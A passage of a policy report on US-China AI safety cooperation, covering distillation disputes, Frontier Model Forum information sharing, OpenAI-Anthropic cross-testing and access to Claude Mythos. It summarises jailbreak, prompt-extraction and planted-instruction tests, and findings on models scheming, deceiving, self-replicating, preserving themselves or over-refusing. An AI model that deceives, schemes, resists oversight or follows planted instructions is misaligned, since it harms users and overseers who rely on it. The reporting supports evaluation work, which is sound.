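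Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had used resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts, so that a new account could replace any that Anthropic banned.

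| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship | Synchronised requests, shared payment methods, and data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and work by AI agents | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
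| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 1 per cent. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but would have less reason to switch so many accounts at once.

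In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and later that month OpenAI alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven laboratories in China (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

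Outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind Anthropic's figures. A Reuters review in November provided better, independent evidence. It examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review makes it hard to dismiss the whole complaint as an invention, but it does not confirm each company's numbers. A count of exchanges also does not show how much a Chinese model improved as a result.

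### The Forum's new task

On the day of Anthropic's accusation, the Frontier Model Forum published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which argues that the practice is a safety risk because a company can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. For example, a distilled model might write code very well but have learned little of the original's refusal to help with cyberattacks.

Bloomberg reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). According to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the Washington think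 tank FDD welcomed the information sharing as a strong first step.

The companies can detect more together because each sees only its own traffic. If Anthropic bans a network of accounts, the same operators may turn up at OpenAI, where staff could recognise them by their internet addresses or methods. Some of this exchange had begun by February, when Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms and that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories.

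The American government encouraged the work. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House called on companies and officials to share more information about distillation and coordinate their defences. In June, Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under competition and export control law. He argued that efforts to protect American critical infrastructure would fail without parallel action against adversarial distillation (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

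The safety argument is sound when the company that copies a model adds no good safeguards of its own. But the members also have a financial interest. According to an unnamed Bloomberg source, American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost Silicon Valley laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. The members designed their sharing agreement to address dangers to national security and public safety, but it now also helps protect their sales.

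### Chinese replies

Officials, state media and academics have responded to the accusations more readily than the accused companies. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it.

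State media described the April cooperation as a sign of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

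The fullest academic reply, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accuses the Americans of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the Alpaca and Vicuna models on data from OpenAI's models without being accused of theft. The American coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

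These examples are not equally good. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to use, so Cursor did not need fraudulent accounts to get it. Alpaca and Vicuna were university projects, though they show that researchers considered the technique normal. The lawsuit is the most embarrassing example for Anthropic, but it does not settle whether the Chinese companies broke Anthropic's rules.

Fudan's essay also argues that distillation cannot explain China's progress. DeepSeek designed more efficient ways for a model to process long texts, and it could not have copied those designs from a chatbot's answers. That is a fair reply to Anthropic's statement that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. But a company can do original engineering and also train on a competitor's outputs, and neither side has measured how much each practice contributed.

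The essay is only partly right to complain that detecting distillation was never part of the Forum's stated agenda. The 2025 agreement did not mention distillation, but it did cover attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and fraudulent accounts fit that description. The distinction may not matter much to a Chinese company, because the Forum is now helping its competitors watch it.

### Partners and suspects

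The Forum already has much of what a US-China safety exchange would need: agreed categories, rules on use, a secure system and specialists who know their counterparts. But if Moonshot joined on the present terms, it could see the technical traces that American companies use to recognise its accounts. It would also have to promise to use other members' information only for safety, while OpenAI and Anthropic accuse it of breaking their terms of service. Even if the accusations were false, Moonshot would have little reason to share information with a body that treats it as a suspect.

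The Forum itself says that companies stop sharing information when they fear penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. Admitting a Chinese developer now would raise all three fears, and the six existing members might share less with one another.

Excluding Chinese developers can also make their models less safe. A jailbreak that works on several American models may work on a Chinese one too, and a developer that learned of it in time could fix the model before releasing its weights. If Anthropic is right that distilled models have Claude's abilities without its safeguards, that is a reason to guard against the companies that make them, but also to help them with safety, because they are among the developers who most need advice on safeguards.

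Information about threats is the hardest to share because it may concern the Chinese companies themselves. American companies can share vulnerabilities more easily once they have fixed them in their own models. A warning that models have begun to show a dangerous ability could also be useful without an explanation of how the tester elicited it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, American companies formed another national grouping. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for SpaceX's AI business signed a "super intelligence" accord with President Trump. The group includes Musk, who is outside the Forum, but not Forum members Microsoft and Amazon.

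The signatories promised four layers of control, according to Beijing News' *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) ("Several US technology companies sign agreement to strengthen safety controls on frontier AI models"). Each company will set up internal controls to stop its models from breaking into computer systems, and a team to run those controls and correct problems. An independent outside body will assess the controls and the team, and an independent committee of the company's board will check that the company fixes any problems this body finds. The companies will also monitor their models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and meet regularly to develop standards.

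Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The outside review could still be useful to Chinese developers if the companies publish the results.

The regular meetings could help an exchange with China. If the American companies agree on a testing standard, Chinese developers would have one proposal to discuss instead of six. But an American standard could also hinder the exchange, because Chinese specialists have already said that China will not accept rules the United States has defined alone. Trump agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents, but only days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The companies would therefore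 take a political risk by inviting a Chinese developer to their meetings.

### Ways to include Chinese developers

The Forum could make Chinese companies observers instead of members, since it plans to share some information with non-members. Observers could receive test methods and warnings about repaired vulnerabilities, but no information about threats. The six members would have to agree, and they would need assurance from American officials that the arrangement was legal. A Chinese observer would probably need its own government's approval too. It would also have to contribute something, because companies will not keep sharing with a partner that gives nothing back. The arrangement looks unlikely while several members are publicly accusing the obvious candidates.

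With a separate body under a neutral host, Chinese companies would not have to join an organisation that defends its members against them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which develops open standards for AI agents, shows that mixed membership is still possible. In October 2026 it admitted Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company linked to Alibaba, and by then it had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). However, a list of working jailbreaks contains secrets, unlike the open standards that the foundation develops.

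A new safety body would therefore need strict rules on who sees what information, a staff that both sides trust, and money from both countries so that neither controls it. Singapore, which hosted the 2025 meeting on research priorities, would be a plausible host. The members would also have to leave the distillation dispute to governments and courts, because otherwise it would dominate the meetings.

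The Forum could instead exchange information with China's AI Industry Alliance. Each body would collect information from its own members and decide what to pass on, so OpenAI would not have to deal directly with DeepSeek. The two bodies would need a written agreement, common definitions and named contacts. The alliance would also need a confidential way to gather information from its companies. Because the alliance belongs to a government-affiliated academy, American companies should assume that the Chinese government will see whatever they send.

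That limits the exchange to material that both governments could safely read, such as the paper the Forum published in July 2026 on testing models in several languages for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Chinese, and Chinese specialists are well placed to write tests that would reveal this. If the work went well, the two bodies could start warning each other before publishing a new jailbreak, giving developers in both countries time to fix their models.

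## Laboratories testing each other's models

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum warn each other about weaknesses they have found. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. They nearly signed a second agreement in 2026. No American laboratory has announced a similar agreement with a Chinese one, but testers in each country already examine the other's models without an agreement.

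### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies published their results on 27 August 2025. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, and OpenAI usually tested them with this setting on.

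OpenAI's staff accessed Claude through its public API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests, so the testers could see more of how each model behaved by itself than an ordinary customer could.

| OpenAI's test | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
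| Conflicting instructions | Replayed conversations in which a user pushes the model to break its operator's rules | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each | Claude, o3 and o4-mini resisted most attempts; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
| Factual accuracy | Asked hard questions without letting the model search the web | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less but made more things up |
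| Scheming | Gave the model chances to deceive people or pursue hidden aims | o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off |

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, reported wrongdoing, tried to preserve themselves or helped people cause harm, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. It found no serious misalignment, meaning no model seemed to pursue badly wrong goals. The o3 model behaved best. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

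OpenAI said these findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. It learned more from the unusual scenarios Anthropic had written, such as those about whistleblowing, because its own tests focused on other things.

The exchange also exposed faults in the tests. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak tests, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and attributed most of the gap to errors by the grading software. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide a prejudice against babies, old people and people with disabilities. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which ignored the prejudice and explained how to screen all applicants by the same lawful criteria.

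The conversations about conflicting instructions had a different weakness. People had written them while looking for flaws in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word. Claude may have other flaws that those conversations would never reveal. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

Both companies limited the access they gave. They tested only models already on sale, and OpenAI's testers never had Claude's weights, so they could not retrain the model or study its internal workings. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so the published faults were in models it was replacing. Anthropic also cut OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged misuse at around this time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025).

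### The agreement that failed in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed another round in 2026, this time under a legally binding agreement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks that September. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("Report: OpenAI and Anthropic in talks to stress-test each other"), gives the main terms. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

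OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage in talks about testing each other's models, then dropped the plan, according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Neither company has publicly explained why. Ehsan, who writes about the companies as investments, suggests three obstacles: the tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, it could use that model's answers to train its own (distillation), and its warnings could be used against the competitor in court.

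The first two seem weaker than the third. OpenAI and Anthropic showed each other weaknesses in 2025 and published many of them. As for distillation, OpenAI's main jailbreak test needed only about 1,200 prompts per model, and a model that behaves well refuses most of them. The smallest case Anthropic alleged in February 2026, against DeepSeek, involved more than 150,000 exchanges. Limiting the number of requests would therefore deal with much of the danger, although tests of AI agents need longer exchanges, which would be more useful to a copier.

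Legal liability is harder to remove by contract. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing that a model was dangerous and OpenAI kept selling it, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning in court. Ehsan concludes that the first company to volunteer takes on this risk while its rivals avoid it, so cross-testing will probably have to become compulsory. This may well be right for a permanent scheme. But a company's own testers also write down what they find, so refusing outside tests does not prevent a written record of a model's dangers.

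Elon Musk sees the legal liability as an advantage. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety problems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By September he wanted each company to run its rivals' tests on every new model before release. Competitors would get API access and could say publicly that a model was unsafe if its developer ignored a serious problem. Musk expected the threat of lawsuits to push developers to fix such problems, and said the scheme could start without a new law.

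He also said it would have to include China, and suggested that leading companies in both countries agree to review one another's models, as 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026) ("For safer AI, let rivals find the faults first") reported. This would be much more ambitious than the agreement OpenAI and Anthropic had just failed to sign, which left out unreleased models. An American lawsuit would also be less of a threat to a company whose staff and assets are mostly in China.

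The two American companies continued to cooperate. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Ehsan also objects that if two dominant laboratories certify each other, they may keep smaller competitors out of the market without making anybody safer. Chinese developers might share this objection.

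### Tests that already cross the Pacific

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested American models since at least 2025. Its July 2025 study covered 18 models, nine American, eight Chinese and one French. The American ones included closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Meta's open-weight Llama models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory placed the results in three zones. A model in the green zone was suitable for routine use, one in the yellow zone needed stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released until the danger had been reduced. No model reached the red zone. The results for the seven risks were:

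- **Cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research:** every model was green.
- **Self-replication and deception:** most models were green, but some reasoning models were yellow.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** most models were yellow, because they were good at changing people's minds.
- **Biological and chemical weapons:** the testers could not rule out yellow for most models.
- **Collusion between AI agents:** the testers assigned no zone.

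Newer models tended to have worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results on extreme risks were similar to his company's (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). His remark was general and did not compare scores, but it suggests that American developers would recognise the problems that Chinese testers find. The two sides also use some of the same tools, since the Shanghai team ran part of its work on Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

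The February 2026 update covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. In hacking exercises, the models quickly solved easy and moderately hard tasks but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from mistakes. Models have since improved a great deal, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score showed in October.

Some of the update's other findings may last longer. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of the data used to train it further was flawed. Among the remedies they tested, one kind of extra training reduced the effect of manipulation on models' opinions by up to 62 per cent without making the models less able. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection to AI agents that had picked up bad habits from their own past work. An American laboratory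 could use any of these results without giving anything in return.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company had released the models' weights. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek has since replaced these models, so the figures do not describe its current ones.

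The Shanghai study had also included R1-0528, but its results are hard to compare with the American ones because the Americans reported percentages and the Shanghai team reported zones. The two also differed in tone, with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presenting the American evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security findings may be sound, but a Chinese developer would have reason to read them as advertising for its competitors. Results would be harder to dismiss if both sides had agreed on how to produce them.

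### An unequal exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic could offer each other equivalent access to their models because both sell closed models, but an American and a Chinese laboratory usually could not make such an equal exchange.

| | Chinese open-weight model | Closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a test | Anyone can download the model | The company has to give the tester access |
| Safeguards | The tester can strip them out or retrain the model | The tester works behind them unless the company relaxes them |
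| Privacy of the test | The tester can run it without the developer knowing | The company can see every prompt |
| Repeating the test | The downloaded copy stays the same | The company can change or withdraw the model |
| Repairing a flaw | The developer cannot change copies already downloaded | The company can update the model for all its customers |

The first four rows favour American testers. This has become more important as Chinese models have improved. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in 2026 with weights that anyone could download. The Shanghai team's 2026 list included exceptions, with closed models from Alibaba and ByteDance and an open-weight one from Google. But for most leading models, an American laboratory would be trading access to its own product for a model it could already download.

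A Chinese developer has more to offer an American laboratory before it releases a model's weights. With API access during a delay like Zhipu's with GLM-5.3, the laboratory could examine a model that it could not yet download. Outside testing is also most useful then, because the developer can no longer fix every copy once the weights are public.

Zhipu would probably want early access to an American model in return, which OpenAI and Anthropic were not prepared to give even to each other. A first exchange would more likely cover released models. The Chinese side would then gain more, since it would get a closed model with some safeguards relaxed, but it could make up the difference by contributing tests. OpenAI found that Claude sometimes resisted harmful requests in Guaraní, a South American language, apparently because it did not understand them. American testers who rely on poor Chinese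 translations could likewise conclude that a model is safe when it has only misunderstood the request.

### Terms the laboratories would need to settle

The partners would first have to choose the models and name the exact versions. The comparison would be fairer if the two models had similar abilities. Zhipu is one possible Chinese partner, because three of its staff have already written a framework on the dangers of open weights with five outside safety specialists from Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

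For a closed model, the company would give testers API accounts in their own names, limit the number of requests, and list in writing the safeguards it had switched off. The 2026 draft between OpenAI and Anthropic already includes a rule against keeping data, which could be reused. A Chinese tester would still need legal access to a service that some American companies do not sell in China.

Choosing the tests would take longer. The four-risk test that Bucknall and colleagues proposed would lead the partners to test for false answers rather than hacking. The partners would also need to agree on what counts as harmful. Chinese regulators treat some political content as a safety problem, and an American company would not accept a lower score for a model that discussed Tiananmen Square. The simplest solution would be to test only for harms that both countries recognise, such as help with fraud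 or drug-making.

Singer wants the two governments to discuss testing and would let them compare how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave. But Singer says they should not share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data. These limits are sensible for talks between officials but awkward for laboratories that test each other's models, because a developer can hardly fix a flaw without knowing which prompt exposed it.

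The partners could avoid this problem by leaving out the most dangerous subjects. On other subjects, the tester would give the full prompt only to the model's developer, who would have a fixed time to respond before anyone else learned of it. The partners should also decide in advance what to do if a test meant to be harmless reveals a serious danger. The developer of a closed model can restrict the service while working on a repair, but the developer of a released open-weight model might have to warn users instead.

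The 2025 exchange is a good example of how to publish results. Both companies published on the same day, and OpenAI listed the reasons why its comparison might be unfair. American and Chinese partners would also need to promise to publish whatever the result, or each would be tempted to cancel when its own model did badly. They could not stop a politician from using the figures, but they could publish the method and the developer's reply beside the figures.

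### Why sample size matters

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each test the same model with 200 prompts. In this invented example, the American laboratory finds 24 harmful answers (12 per cent) and the Chinese laboratory finds 36 (18 per cent). A newspaper could report that the Chinese laboratory found 50 per cent more harmful answers, and each side might suspect the other of bias.

The difference is 6 percentage points, but each laboratory has seen only a sample of the model's possible answers. If the two sets of prompts are independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

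√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far on either side of the difference, from about −1 to 13 points. It includes both zero and a real gap of 10 points, so the results do not show whether the laboratories agree or disagree.

With the same percentages, each laboratory would have needed about 270 prompts for the interval to exclude zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap between 12 and 18 per cent, each would need about 550. The prompts have to be separate questions, because a model that refuses one version of a question is likely to refuse many of the others, so 20 rewordings give less information than 20 different questions.

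The laboratories could learn more from 200 prompts if they both used the same ones and recorded each answer. For example, all 24 prompts that produced harmful answers in the American test might also do so in the Chinese test, along with 12 others. If chance alone decided which laboratory got the harmful answer to each of those 12 prompts, all 12 harmful answers would come from the same laboratory only about once in 2,000 times. The partners would then know that something differed between the two tests, and could read the 12 pairs of answers to find out what.

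The cause might simply be the grader. Twelve answers are only 6 per cent of 200, and a grading program that misjudges polite refusals, as OpenAI's did, could easily get that many wrong. The laboratories should therefore agree on the prompts, settings, grading rules and number of questions before either runs the test, so that neither can later pick the version that suits it.

### What a neutral host could change

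A host in a third country could run both sets of tests. It would download the Chinese model, get API access to the American one, and use the same prompts and grader for both. Each company would receive detailed results for its own model and only the totals for the other's. No Chinese competitor would then hold an account with relaxed safeguards, which should ease American fears of distillation.

The host could also check that the American company had not supplied a version that was safer than the one it sells. The host could buy ordinary access under another name, repeat some of the questions and compare the answers, allowing for the safeguards that the company had relaxed for the main test. The host could write new prompts for each round to stop either developer from training a model to pass.

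A neutral host could not make the access equal. It could retrain the Chinese model to test how easily the safeguards can be removed, but it could do the same with the American model only if the company handed over the weights, which is very unlikely. A host also would not remove the liability problem, because a written warning from a neutral body might be even stronger evidence in court than one from a competitor.

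Finding a host that both sides trust would be difficult. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes as examples of independent evaluators that could help standardise such tests. Britain's institute has the experience, and its software is already used in Shanghai, but Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models before release. The industry would fund it and the American government would oversee it, so Chinese companies would be unlikely to see it as neutral.

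Singapore is more plausible politically as a host. It would need staff who can tell a real danger from a grading error, and enough computing power to run very large models, since one model on the Shanghai team's 2026 list has a trillion parameters. A first round could use models that both companies have already replaced, so the host could find faults in its method before scoring their current products.

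## Access to Claude Mythos and the law on sharing across the border

The developer of a closed model normally decides who may test it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos, only to selected partners, none of them Chinese. In June the American government ordered the company to shut out every foreign national, an order that lasted 18 days. By December, Anthropic's own terms were the main barrier to Chinese institutions' access to Mythos. Export law matters more for other kinds of sharing, especially when the Chinese partner is on the Entity List, but laboratories avoid a good deal of sharing that it permits.

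### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a common tool for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model could also write working attacks. In one case it combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

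Anthropic decided not to make this version of Claude Mythos generally available. It gave access to the partners in a new scheme, Project Glasswing, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic would provide up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented this as a head start for defenders before other developers caught up. It also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

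The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but still had no Chinese member, as MacCarthy and Schonander noted in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A Chinese think tank had asked for access to Mythos, but Dario Amodei refused.

### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the Commerce Department informed the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

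The government had apparently heard of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another American company had warned senior officials about it. Anthropic played down the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with clear procedures. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government did not publish its own evidence when it issued the order.

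On 26 June a further letter let Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the option of reimposing the controls.

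Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. They may have been describing how Anthropic was distributing the model at the time, since the company had announced the end of the controls on both models.

The order hardly affected China directly, since Anthropic does not sell there. It affected Canadians and Europeans far more, and some European politicians complained that Washington now had a "kill switch". In the same weeks, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Any laboratory that plans to let a foreign partner test a closed model has to accept that the government could stop the test within an afternoon.

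### Reactions in China

Mythos made some Chinese specialists take official talks more seriously. It also confirmed an old suspicion among Chinese observers, described by Geopolitechs, that America proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure and restrictions when the lead is large. The programme excluded China, and the company behind it wanted a decisive American lead.

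The official Chinese warning that summer was about a different product, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which many Chinese programmers used despite the company's ban. At the end of June, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026) recorded an allegation that the tool contained hidden code to detect people in China or behind Chinese proxies and mark their requests without telling them.

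On 8 July a security platform run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The tool could send a user's location and identity markers to remote servers without consent, according to The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code*. Anthropic replied that the code was an experiment to counter abuse, not a backdoor (McCann, 2026, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*).

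Alibaba classed Claude Code as high-risk and banned its staff from using it from 10 July, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation the month before. Employees had to switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding platform, so the ban also suited the company commercially.

Both descriptions of the code could be accurate. A company that bars Chinese users needs some way to recognise them, and users can fairly object to software that sends information about them without their permission. The dispute matters for cross-border testing because a Chinese laboratory that examined Claude through Anthropic's software would want a written list of what the software records about the tester.

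### The argument over defensive access

The case for letting Chinese defenders use Mythos is that China and other countries use some of the same software. Chinese banks and hospitals also run Linux, and when a Glasswing partner fixes open-source code, the fix protects them too. But nobody in the project had a particular reason to examine software that only Chinese companies make, although people elsewhere use some of it and criminals could attack others through it.

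Keeping the model from China also gained little time. Amodei estimated that Chinese developers were only six to twelve months behind Mythos, according to Geopolitechs. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, may not equal Mythos, but it soon gave Chinese defenders and criminals a strong tool.

But nobody knows how to share such a model's defensive abilities without its offensive ones, because anyone who can find a flaw to repair it can also exploit it. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence agencies would see the flaws before anyone had fixed them. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, so the suspicion is mutual. Access would also have let a Chinese user train another model on Mythos's answers.

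Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, called defensive access "politically radioactive" in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him and would leave the subject off the agenda of the official dialogue, but they want the two countries to work together on making open-source models safer.

Anthropic's refusal in April was defensible, given how little anyone could have done to control a Chinese institution's use of the model. The objections to sharing what the model finds are much weaker. Anthropic already reports flaws to the people who maintain the software. For unrepaired flaws, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the report, so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing it now. Anthropic or a partner could also examine widely used Chinese products and report flaws to the manufacturers, who would get the repair without using the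 model. The two-day reporting rule would still be a drawback, because the ministry might learn of a flaw before customers had the update.

### The position in December 2026

The June controls no longer apply to either model. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, through a three-tier programme, and the Glasswing members have moved into one of its tiers. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before its release, but compliance is voluntary (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order does not change Chinese testers' access.

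Anthropic's terms still exclude Chinese companies. RTÉ reported that in September 2025 Anthropic barred any business more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, wherever the business operates. The rule therefore excludes a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba as well as Alibaba itself. Anthropic said it barred such subsidiaries because they could use Claude to build things that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence services.

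Since 19 November, the Commerce Department's newest rule has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant remote computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A safety test of one large model needs a few dozen at most. The rule could still complicate a neutral testing centre in Singapore, because new shipments of advanced chips there now require a licence unless the buyer is American.

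American policy may change again soon. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a government still undecided whether to bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them more strictly.

### What an American laboratory may share

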